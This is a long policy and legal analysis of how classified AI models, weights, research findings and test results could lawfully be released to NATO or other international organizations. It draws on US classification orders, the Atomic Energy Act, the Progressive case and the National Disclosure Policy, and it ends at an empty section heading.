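# Sharing classified AI models and research with international organizations: the NATO and atomic-information precedents

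## What would be shared, with whom, and which rules stand in the way

A release is an authorized communication of classified information to a foreign government or an international organization. Since the Cold War, the United States has released military plans, intelligence and some nuclear weapons information to NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states. AI raises the same legal problem. Several states might want to run a joint project, meaning a shared AI development effort through an existing or new organization, and one of them may hold a secret model or research result. Whether that state may release it depends mostly on rules that legislators and officials wrote for documents, weapons designs and machinery.

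### Classified information and who may see it

Classified information is information a government has formally marked as secret because its disclosure would damage national security. In the United States, Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have more regularly set the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), now in force, defines three levels by the harm an official expects from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. NATO and a number of states add a lower level called Restricted, which is unrelated to Restricted Data, the American category for nuclear information.

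To see classified information, a person must have a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is an official finding, normally made after a background check, that the person is eligible for access up to a certain level. A need to know is a decision that the person requires this particular information for a lawful government task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance but no part in a project is therefore not entitled to see its files. Under the American order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement.

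International organizations rarely vet their own staff. Under the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), a guide for security officials, a person's own state usually does the vetting, so the UK vets a Briton who takes a job at NATO headquarters. An organization with staff from thirty countries therefore relies on about thirty vetting services, and a state that shares secrets with it trusts all of them.

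### What a state could hand over

Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. The files can be terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying them is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. Copies can't be recalled, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, treats the publication of weights as irreversible. A secret transfer to one organization is more limited than publication because the receiver can promise to guard the files and destroy them on request, but the giver would have to trust the receiver to keep that promise.

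Training code is the software that turns data into weights. It is as easy to copy as any other text and as hard to get back, although a full training system of tens of thousands of lines is too long for a person to memorize.

Training data can be copied like any other file. The main obstacle is its size, and the giver cannot retrieve it once it is shared. If the data includes intelligence reports or recordings from an ally's sensors, the state or agency that produced each item, known as its originator, keeps a say over who else may see it.

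Research findings can be passed on without a file, and they can't be taken back once someone has heard them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), drew on a workshop with twenty specialists in AI and security. Participants said some of the most valuable ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

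Test results are usually short documents, easy to copy and impossible to take back once shared, though they lose value when a newer model replaces the one tested. They can be secret even when the model itself is sold to the public. In June 2026 the White House issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set out a policy of working with companies on AI security. In its third section, the White House told several departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models.

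Hosted access lets people use a model over a network while its weights stay with the owner, so users have no weights to copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what a host can still do after letting users in: update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, revoke access, or shut the system down. None of this works on a downloaded copy. However, a user can train a smaller model to imitate the hosted one from its answers, a technique known as distillation. Users also risk losing access, because the owner can withdraw it at any time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, draws that lesson from June 2026, when a US export directive led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all its customers.

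A government could easily guard the wrong thing if it doesn't distinguish between weights and research findings. Stolen or donated weights give immediate capability, whereas a finding gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because the holder can apply it to one generation of models after another. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. But a training method is of little use to an organization without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A NATO command that only wants to use a model mainly needs the weights, while a joint laboratory with a large data center could find a few pages on how the giver trained its model more useful than the model itself.

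### Who would receive it

NATO is legally the easiest international organization to share classified AI models and research with. The United States is a member, all members have accepted common standards for protecting one another's secrets, and NATO staff work with classified material every day.

A new body created by treaty, such as a joint AI laboratory, would start with none of this. Existing agreements between its founders would not automatically cover it. The UK government's *UK Hungary Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2026), for instance, defines a third party as any state, international organization or person that is neither bound by the agreement nor subject to a classified contract. Under that definition, a laboratory founded by Britain and Hungary would be a third party until it took on obligations of its own. It would also need secure premises, and the companies that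 build the models do not offer a high standard to copy. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that the two companies stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels.

The US Code's *Restrictions on intelligence sharing with United Nations* bars the United States from giving intelligence information to the UN, its affiliated organizations or their officials unless the President first certifies to Congress that procedures are in place to protect American sources and methods. The President can waive the restriction, also by written certification, under a clause that appears in the provision's earlier numbering, *50 USC 404g*. The restriction covers only intelligence, so it might not apply to a model that a defense laboratory trained on its own engineering data, but it probably would apply to one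 trained on intercepted messages. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 among its references. A panel that assesses risks would presumably find test results more useful than model weights.

### Four sets of rules

Ordinary classification is the broadest of the four. It rests on the executive order and applies to information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls. For the purpose of release, the order counts an "international organization of governments" as a foreign government, so the same definition covers NATO, a treaty laboratory and a UN agency. Officials who send classified information outside the executive branch must ensure that it receives equivalent protection there. A President can change these rules without asking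 Congress because they come from the President.

Restricted Data is the US legal category for information on nuclear weapons, nuclear weapons material and its use to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes this information secret without any official having to classify it. The executive order leaves Restricted Data to the Act, along with Formerly Restricted Data, which is information on the military use of nuclear weapons that officials have moved out of Restricted Data but that still needs a special agreement before it can go abroad. Few AI models would contain either, though one trained on weapons design records might. Section 144 of the Act would allow the United States to share such a model with only one kind of international body, a regional defense organization to which it is a party, and section 123 would require an agreement for cooperation first. NATO qualifies as such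 an organization, but a UN panel or a civilian research laboratory does not.

A secrecy order forbids publishing or disclosing an invention described in a patent application. It can apply to a private inventor who has no government contract and may never come under the classification system. If a company applies to patent a new training method and receives such an order, it needs the US government's permission to share the method with colleagues in an international project, however friendly the other members are.

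Export controls cover goods, software and technology that are sensitive but not classified. A company may need a license from the Commerce Department before it sends such an item abroad or shares it with a foreign national, even inside the United States. These controls matter for AI because private companies own most of the leading models, and an unclassified model may still need a license before it can be shared with an international organization.

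A single delivery of weights, code and documents can fall under several of the four sets of rules at once, and permission under one does not provide permission under the others.

### Why US law matters most, and how Britain handles release

American companies make most of the closed models that other states would want access to, and the US government has shown that it will decide who gets them. Before NATO's July summit in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was choosing which allies could use the models most capable of cyber operations. Leading Chinese developers are the other obvious source, but they have published the weights of many of their models, which states can download without anyone sharing secrets.

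Britain's experience in 2026 illustrates this dependence. The country has a well-funded AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, but no major AI developer of its own. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from the institute until American officials judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the administration reversed course in October. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about its permanence. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also carried his remarks. Since the United States held back even commercial models from one of its closest allies, it would probably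 not share classified ones more freely.

Britain applies much the same tests as the United States when it shares classified material, but its rules rest less on law. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) describes a system that is administrative rather than statutory, though it operates within domestic law. Under UK government guidance from 2020, officials should provide classified material to a foreign government or an international organization only if there is a demonstrable business requirement, the recipient has a clear need to know and is able and willing to protect the material, the originator has consented beforehand, and the two sides have agreed on security arrangements. Those arrangements may be a binding treaty, which the Cabinet Office negotiates for the whole government, or a narrower defense arrangement made by the Ministry of Defence, often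 a memorandum of understanding. According to the UK government's *Guidance 1.7 Frequently Asked Questions*, British bodies must now also follow an International Classifications Policy, which the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group supplies on request.

Small mismatches between national classification systems can cause trouble in a joint project. For example, Britain has no Confidential level and generally handles a partner's Confidential papers as Secret. The guidance therefore warns British officials not to demand a Secret clearance from foreigners who want to read their own country's Confidential material.

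### The questions in order

A US government lawyer with a proposed transfer on the desk would work through these questions:

1. Which secrecy rules cover each item: the weights, the code, the data, the findings and the test results?
2. Who has to approve the release of any classified item, and has its originator agreed?
3. Has the receiving body accepted a security agreement, and can it meet the standard in practice?
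4. Does anything in the package count as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, and if so, is the receiver eligible and the necessary agreement in force?
5. Does a secrecy order cover any invention in the package?
6. Do the unclassified items need an export license?
7. Does the receiver need the weights at all, or would hosted access be enough?

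## Deciding which secrecy rules apply to a model

A lawyer reviewing a proposal to share a model first has to determine whether the model is legally secret. Many powerful models aren't, because ordinary classification doesn't cover what a company makes for itself. Nuclear weapons information is the exception, since it is secret no matter who produces it.

### The test for ordinary classification

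Executive Order 13526 still sets the test. In August 2026 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the US government, named it as the source of the current rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under the White House order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

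1. The official has original classification authority, meaning written authority to decide in the first instance that something is secret.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

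The order's list of classifiable subjects would rarely exclude an AI model. It includes scientific and technological matters "relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, which together cover most of what a government would want to hide about AI. The order also treats recorded information in any medium as a document, so a file of weights qualifies.

An official could easily describe the damage that disclosure would cause for a model that finds flaws in the software of American warships, but would find this harder for a general model that is merely better than its rivals at most things. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, it stays unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the lower level applies. Neither rule gives an outsider grounds to sue.

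Employees, contractors and grantees often have no authority to classify information. If they produce something that seems to need classifying, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This procedure suits AI fairly well because developers may not learn what a model can do until they have trained it.

The official must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy. The usual term is ten years, extendable to 25 for most subjects. Ten years is a long time in AI, so an event, such as the public release of an equally capable model, might be more sensible.

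### Why a company's model usually falls outside the test

A model that a company trains with its own money and for its own customers normally fails the second condition. Officials can't classify its weights under the order, even if they are certain that publishing them would cause exceptionally grave damage. They would have to use another power, as they did with the export directive against Anthropic. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, that directive shut down the company's most advanced models for nineteen days.

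A government purchase can affect which secrecy rules apply to a model, depending on what the agency buys. An agency owns a model it buys outright, but not one it subscribes to. A licensed copy on the agency's own computers is a less clear case. The agency controls that copy, but it would struggle to argue that it controls the information in it while the company sells the same model to other customers.

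Commissioned models are a simpler case, because the order covers information produced "for" the government. The government can therefore classify a company's work on a model built under a defense contract, even if no government employee worked on the code. The contract doesn't make the company's other models subject to the order, so a developer can run a classified project alongside an ordinary commercial business.

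If the government took over a laboratory, it would control everything there and could classify the weights, the training code and the unpublished findings. But it couldn't recall papers the laboratory had already published or weights the public had already downloaded.

The order's category of "foreign government information" includes information that the US government produces under a joint arrangement with an international organization, if the arrangement requires confidentiality. This category is one of the eight listed subjects, and the order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of such information damages national security. An American official could therefore classify the US contribution to a joint model without showing what harm a leak would do. The project's founders would probably want to settle in its agreement which results they intend to publish.

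### Research findings

The order also bars officials from classifying some research that the government owns, namely basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". This presumably exempts a government-funded study of why neural networks work on examples outside their training data, but not a study of how to train a model to jam enemy radar.

Most findings that another state would want fall between these two. Suppose a national laboratory discovers a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. The method would help a translation service as much as a weapons program. The order doesn't define basic research, so an official could call the method engineering, or could argue that anything which improves AI is clearly related to national security. The second argument is too broad, because it would remove the protection from nearly all AI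 research. The order also forbids classifying information to "restrain competition", which would make it difficult to justify keeping a method secret merely to protect one company's lead.

A researcher with authorized access who thinks an agency has classified a finding improperly can challenge the decision and eventually appeal to an interagency panel. The panel's rulings bind the whole government unless the President changes them, but the process is slow. ISOO reported more than 1,200 pending appeals, over half of which reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline. An appeal may therefore not be decided in time for someone who hopes to share a finding with foreign colleagues this year.

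Sometimes a private laboratory independently makes the same discovery as the government. The laboratory's version is unclassified, but the government's remains classified until an official declassifies it. The easiest way to help an international partner may then be to send it the laboratory's published paper.

### Restricted Data is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, restricts information by subject. Its definition, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers "all data concerning" three subjects: the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition applies even if the government does not own the information and no official has described the harm a leak would do.

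Read literally, the definition would cover a textbook on power reactors. To avoid this, the Act, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires the Atomic Energy Commission to determine from time to time which data people can publish "without undue risk" and to declassify it. The Energy Department now has this role. A lawyer therefore has to check whether the information falls within one of the three subjects and, if it does, whether the department has already declassified it.

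Markings don't reliably show whether information is Restricted Data, because it can be Restricted Data before any official has seen it. The Energy Department booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* is meant to help people recognize unmarked examples. An agency that assembles training data from old defense files would need to search for Restricted Data before training, since removing it from a finished model is much harder.

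The status of nuclear information can also change. The Energy and Defense Departments jointly decide what becomes Formerly Restricted Data, and a later provision lets them return weapon design information to the stricter Restricted Data category. A model trained on Formerly Restricted Data could therefore contain Restricted Data a few years later.

People often call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work. Under the Act, anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can face fines and prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone about to break the law.

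### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the government used that last power against the magazine *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for it on how a hydrogen bomb works, using publicly available information and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

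On March 9, Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Wisconsin, temporarily barred publication of any Restricted Data in the article, as he recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He granted a preliminary injunction later that month. According to an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, the case is one of the few in American history in which a court has blocked the publication of a story.

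The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information, which left little to protect. According to The Progressive, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran Morland's article on the cover of its November issue. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

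The case is a weak precedent. A preliminary injunction is temporary, and a district court's opinion doesn't bind other courts. The appeal was dismissed, so no higher court decided whether the government may suppress information that a private citizen has worked out without access to secrets. Warren's ruling also rested on more than the statute. LexPlug's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, a summary for law students, describes the rule as requiring proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable harm". A company that wanted to publish a model could argue that publication would fall well short of that standard.

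The weakness matters much less when the government itself wants to share a model. The constitutional dispute concerned a private publisher's freedom. An agency that holds a model containing Restricted Data cannot claim that freedom, and it must follow the Act whether or not Warren was right.

### Can a model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson apply the Act first to a model's outputs and then to its weights. If a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon, the answer may be Restricted Data, even if the model pieced it together from public sources as Morland did. The weights might also be born secret if they hold nuclear information that the public could retrieve. They think this risk is greatest for models with published weights, because the developer can't filter the outputs. If a company keeps the weights private and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the outputs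 would be secret.

The argument about outputs is the stronger of the two. A written explanation of a weapon design is data about the design of atomic weapons, and the Act has no exception for machine-written text. To convict the developer of a crime, however, prosecutors would have to show intent or reason to believe that someone would use the information against the United States. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own public warnings about nuclear risks could count as evidence of this, which would unfortunately penalize companies for being candid.

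Whether a model's weights are Restricted Data depends on what it means for a model to "contain" information. The easiest case is a model that was trained on a secret design document and can repeat it nearly word for word. Its weights work like a compressed copy of the document, and it would be odd if changing the file format made the document lawful to share.

A model trained only on public physics, by contrast, may be able to work out a weapon design if a knowledgeable user asks the right series of questions, but the design might not exist anywhere until the model produces it. A capable physicist with a good library is in a similar position, and nobody thinks the physicist's education is Restricted Data. If the ability to derive a secret were enough to make a model Restricted Data, the category would grow as AI improved and could cover most advanced models, including ones that companies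 sell openly. Congress could choose that result, but the phrase "all data concerning" is weak evidence that it did.

A model that was not trained on secrets but gives a complete design in reply to a simple request falls between the two. Morland's case is the closest analogy, since he also combined public facts into something new. But any reader could see the combination in his article, whereas a model's weights are numbers that reveal nothing until someone runs the model. A court could rule either way, and Zhang and Henderson cite no ruling on AI that would settle the question.

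Zhang and Henderson's distinction between open and closed models also has a problem. A filter can stop a model from communicating a secret, but it doesn't change what is in the weights. It makes more sense to ask first what the weights contain and then who could extract it. A company might lawfully run a model behind filters for years, but an international organization that received the weights could quickly remove the filters. Even on Zhang and Henderson's own reasoning, the transfer could make the whole model forbidden, when previously only a few of its answers were.

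They also raise the possibility that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. Those weights would be difficult to find in practice, because a neural network usually spreads what it has learned across a great many weights.

A cautious lawyer would first check whether the training data included Restricted Data. If it did, the safe course is to treat the weights as Restricted Data too. Otherwise, people with the right clearances would have to question the model with its filters removed and judge the answers, since nobody else could recognize a secret design. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for such evaluations and apply them to models with open weights and to systems that can do scientific research on their own. For now, a model that yields a design only after long, expert questioning is probably not Restricted Data itself, although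 the resulting design would be.

### Models trained on classified data

In 2026 the Pentagon was planning to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified information, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The companies would train copies of their models in a data center approved for secret projects. The Pentagon would remain the only owner of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

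The trained copy would almost certainly be classified. Under the order, derivative classification applies when someone incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information or generates it "in new form". That person needs no classification authority but must carry the source's markings over to the new product. The definition predates large language models, but it fits well when an agency trains a model on secret reports and then lets it answer questions about them. If one report in the training set is Top Secret, a careful agency would treat the whole model as Top Secret, because proving that the model had learned nothing from that report would be very difficult.

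A derivative classifier who uses several sources must list them and adopt the longest period of secrecy among them. This is much more work for a model trained on a million files than for a ten-page briefing. The list matters more in an international transfer because it shows which originators have a say in the release.

Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, identified a more immediate danger, that if the whole Defense Department used one model, employees could learn things from it that their clearances don't cover. NATO would face the same problem with staff from many more countries. An administrator can give a user access to only some files in a folder, but can't restrict parts of a model this way unless its developers build separate versions.

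Unclassified training data doesn't guarantee an unclassified model either. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that no single item reveals and that meets the test for secrecy. For example, an agency might train a model on thousands of public shipping records and find that it can predict submarine patrols. A model doesn't quite fit the order's description of a compilation as an aggregation of existing items, but officials could probably classify the model's predictions if they met the test themselves.

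### Commercial models on classified networks

The US government can also bring a commercial model to its secrets without training it on them. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States developed the atomic bomb. The representative arrived with armed security and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating visited the laboratory for Vox in January 2026, and his account of the delivery is quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

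Staff installed the model on a supercomputer called Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August 2025 the model was running there on a classified network, and that researchers at the government's other nuclear weapons laboratories could also use it. Keating writes that the model gained access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons.

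The armed guards don't show that the weights were classified. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to protect them, and it was offering the same model to the public over the internet. Moving a copy onto a secret network doesn't give the government ownership of the model or add any secrets to it. When a scientist asks the model about a warhead, the question, the answer and any log of them may well be Restricted Data, but reading documents while answering doesn't change the model's weights. If the laboratory trained the model further on weapons data, the new weights might contain Restricted Data.

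The copy on Venado would still be a poor one to share, because an agency would have to show that no secret material had been mixed in with it and would probably also need OpenAI's permission. If the United States wanted NATO to have the model, it would do better to get a clean copy from the company, subject to any export license. The lawyer should therefore ask where a particular copy has been as well as which model it is.

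### Secret test results for public models

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), dated June 2, makes secret assessments routine for commercial models with advanced cyber capabilities. It gave officials 60 days to set, alongside the classified benchmarks, the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that threshold.

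Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under terms that protect the developers' intellectual property. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement for new models. A covered model is therefore not automatically classified, and it doesn't become government property through temporary access. The NSA's findings, however, can readily meet the test in Executive Order 13526, because the government produces them and they concern the capabilities of systems.

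Under this arrangement, a company can know less about its own product than the government does. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The order does allow officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn their own scores, but says individual developers without a clearance might not.

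Allies may know even less. In August the White House had finished the voluntary framework but didn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. A NATO cyber unit could therefore buy access to a model without the right to see the American tests of how dangerous it is.

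De Mooy points to a less secretive alternative. Export control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. With a similar threshold for AI, an international organization could learn which models worried the United States without anyone having to release a secret document. It would still need a release to learn which weaknesses the testers had found, and that information is probably more useful for defending its own networks.

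### Which rules govern which material

The table sets out the likely position for each type of material. Several rows can apply to a single package.

| Material | Governing rules | What usually decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model or finding that a company produced for itself | Export controls; a secrecy order is possible if the company applies for a patent | The government doesn't own or control it |
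| Model that the government owns or commissioned | Ordinary classification | Whether an authorized official can describe the damage from a leak |
| Basic research by a government laboratory | Usually no classification | Whether it is clearly related to national security |
| US government's work in a confidential joint project | Ordinary classification, as foreign government information | Whether the project's agreement requires confidentiality |
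| Company model trained further on classified data | Ordinary classification; also the Atomic Energy Act if the data included Restricted Data | The markings on the training data |
| Commercial model copied onto a classified network | Export controls for the company's original; classification or the Atomic Energy Act for secret prompts, answers and logs | Whether anyone has trained the copy on secret data |
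| Government test results for a commercial model | Ordinary classification for the results; export controls for the model | Who produced the results and what they reveal |
| Model trained on Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act, whoever trained it | Whether the Energy Department has declassified the data |
| Model trained on public data that can work out a weapon design | Atomic Energy Act for the design; unsettled for the weights | How readily the model produces the design |

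## Getting permission to release US classified information

Once a lawyer knows that a model or finding is classified, the next step is to find an official with the power to release it. Released information stays classified and the recipient has to protect it, whereas declassification would let anyone have it.

### The President's power and the 1971 directive

The President can release ordinary classified information to any foreign government or international organization. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced control over national security information mainly to the President's constitutional role as commander in chief, so the power doesn't depend on a grant from Congress. But Congress has restricted the sharing of nuclear weapons information and of intelligence meant for the United Nations. Outside those areas, the President could order the release of a classified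 AI model to NATO.

Presidents usually leave the decision to others. According to the CIA's internal memo *Agency Participation in National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee (NDPC)* (1975), the President told the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy in 1946 to control releases of military secrets jointly. In July 1971 the Nixon White House gave the job to the Secretaries of State and Defense in National Security Decision Memorandum 119 (NSDM-119). The two secretaries may share military secrets only where the United States gains a clearly defined advantage and the recipient will protect the secrets about as well as the United States does. They can waive the protection requirement if they expect the advantage to outweigh the risk of a leak.

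NSDM-119 remains the basic policy, according to *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*, a textbook chapter from DSCU, the Pentagon's school for officials who work with foreign militaries. An interagency document, the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), carries it out, and Directive 5230.11 applies NDP-1 inside the Defense Department. DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the government's arms sales manual, labels the current directive "Not for Public Release". The public can read an older version, the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). The manual and the textbook repeat its main rules, so it is probably still a good guide, though details may have changed.

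NDP-1 covers information that the Defense Department produced, commissioned or controls, so it usually wouldn't cover a secret model from a civilian agency. According to the CIA memo, a 1958 presidential directive still governed non-military defense secrets in 1975. Executive Order 13526, including its rules on the originator's consent and equivalent protection, applies whether or not NDP-1 does.

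### Five tests for a release

Under the 1992 directive, an official may release classified military information only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The release fits US foreign policy and security objectives toward the recipient.
2. It would not pose an unreasonable risk to American military technology or operations if the information leaked.
3. The recipient will give the information substantially the same protection as the United States does.
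4. The United States will gain benefits at least equal to the value of the information.
5. The release is limited to what its purpose requires.

The second test is difficult to meet for model weights. However trustworthy the recipient is, the official has to consider what would happen if the weights leaked. Unlike a leaked manual for a fighter aircraft, which doesn't provide the aircraft, leaked weights give whoever obtains them a working model.

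The fourth test relies heavily on judgment. According to the CIA memo, a survey of intelligence releases in 1973 found no objective way to measure the American advantage because the return was often indirect. Under the directive, the benefit can be a matching secret, a technical gain from a cooperative project, or a stronger ally. A NATO command that offered sonar recordings for training a submarine detection model would therefore have a better case than one that offered only goodwill.

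Even a release that passes all five tests can't go ahead until the recipient has accepted security conditions, usually in a general security agreement.

### Where an AI model fits

NDP-1 sorts military information into eight categories. Five of them probably cover most of what a joint project would want, although the definitions in the 1992 directive were not written with AI models in mind.

| Category | AI material likely to fall within it |
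|---|---|
| 2: Military materiel and munitions | A model already in service, with instructions for using and maintaining it |
| 3: Applied research and development | A model still under development, experimental results, research on military uses |
| 4: Production information | Training code, training recipes and other know-how needed to make the model |
| 5: Combined operations, planning and readiness | Plans and readiness data in a model built for a joint exercise or operation |
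| 8: Military intelligence | A model trained on reports about foreign forces |

The other three categories cover general tactics and training, the location and makeup of American forces, and the defense of North America.

Under the directive, development ends when equipment has passed its suitability tests and the military has adopted it, so a model that engineers retrain every month might never clearly leave Category 3. A lawyer could avoid this problem by asking to release one frozen version.

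The policy allows the release of finished equipment more readily than the knowledge behind it. If an ally buys a radar, the United States can release what the ally's crews need to operate and repair it. Research data and production know-how "must be withheld", according to the Department of Defense, because the ally doesn't need them to operate or repair the radar. Know-how would also let the ally build more radars and improve them, long after the original sale.

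Model weights have features of both finished products and production information. They are a finished product, but the holder can copy and alter them without knowing how to produce them. An official could therefore reasonably handle the weights of a model in service more like production information. The directive's template for delegating release authority lets the author specify the allowable forms of software and list items that may be released only as "finished, tested assemblies". A delegation letter could, for example, permit the release of a sealed copy of a model but exclude the training code.

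The restriction on research depends on the purpose of the release. If several states have agreed to do research together, that purpose may require releasing research information. The directive's example of a request for special permission concerns Secret research information for a data exchange on surface-to-air missiles. A joint AI laboratory could make a similar request, but it would need a stronger justification than a command that only wanted to use the finished model.

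### Eligibility levels

A classified annex to NDP-1 sets the highest classification level of information that each country or international organization may receive in each category. An organization might be eligible for Secret information on equipment in service but only Confidential information on research. The annex's charts are Secret, and even a single entry is Confidential if linked to a named recipient, so the founders of a joint project can't simply look up what their organization may receive.

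These levels are maximums. As the DSCU textbook explains, NDP-1 doesn't authorize any release by itself, so an official must still approve each one. A newly founded organization would presumably have no entry, so it would need an exception to receive its first classified information.

The recipient would also have to count as an international organization. Under the 1992 definition, recognized governments must have established the body by international agreement, and it must be able to hold property, make contracts, pursue legal remedies and "obligate its members". A treaty laboratory could meet this definition if its founders drafted the treaty carefully. A loose consortium of national institutes probably couldn't, and the United States would then have to treat a transfer as separate releases to several governments.

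A stricter rule applies at meetings, where American officials must limit what they disclose to the lowest level common to all the nations represented. If nine delegations at a workshop may hear Secret research and the tenth may hear only Confidential, the Americans must stay at Confidential or hold a smaller meeting.

### Who may approve

The Secretary of Defense has delegated release authority to the heads of the military departments and certain other officials, who delegate it further in writing. Foreign disclosure officers make many routine decisions, but they can approve a release only within the limits of the authority delegated to them, and only for information that their own part of the Defense Department originated. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the official who holds original classification authority over the information must also consent in writing,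 unless the originator has already marked it for release to that recipient.

The hardest part of getting permission to release an AI model may be finding everyone who has to consent. If the Navy trained a model on its own recordings, Army reports and data from Britain, it would need the Army's agreement and Britain's express written consent to release it. A company that owned trade secrets in the training code would normally have to agree too. One refusal could block release of the whole model, so agencies would save time by asking for consent before training, when they could still leave out a reluctant contributor's data.

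Some material has its own approval process. NDP-1 doesn't govern atomic information. Under the 1992 directive, a separate committee could release classified material on the security of communications and information systems. A model that finds weaknesses in military networks might need that committee's approval.

The 1992 text loosens the rules in wartime. An American commander in actual or imminent hostilities may disclose information up to Top Secret to an allied force taking part in the fighting, if combined combat operations require it. The commander must then report the disclosure, and officials in Washington can limit further disclosures. This might let a commander share a targeting model's output during a NATO operation, but it would be a poor basis for giving NATO headquarters a permanent copy of the model.

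### Exceptions to the policy

If a proposal exceeds the recipient's level or fails one of the tests, an official must reject it or ask for an exception. The National Disclosure Policy Committee handles most of these requests. State, Defense, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff vote on every case, while other members, such as the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Energy, vote on matters that directly concern them.

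A committee member must sponsor the request. The applicant must explain how the release meets each test, and stock phrases about a friendly government are not enough. For technology, the applicant must also discuss the state of the art, whether the recipient could reverse engineer the item, who else already has it, and how a leak would affect American capabilities. The release of an AI model would be easier to justify if foreign developers had already published one nearly as good.

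The request also has to state whether the exception is for one occasion or a continuing project, and whether the applicant wants to release the material in stages. Members then have ten working days to consider it. According to the CIA memo, the members sought unanimity. If they disagreed, the chairman could propose a decision, and a department that objected could appeal as far as the Secretary of Defense.

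Exceptions were common in the committee's early years. The committee recorded about 350 requests from 1970 to 1974. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense approved 43 of them and told the committee afterward. Those two officials can still grant exceptions on their own. A joint AI project with strong political support could therefore win an exception even if the committee were divided, although atomic information and other agencies' intelligence would still need separate approval.

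### The rule against false impressions

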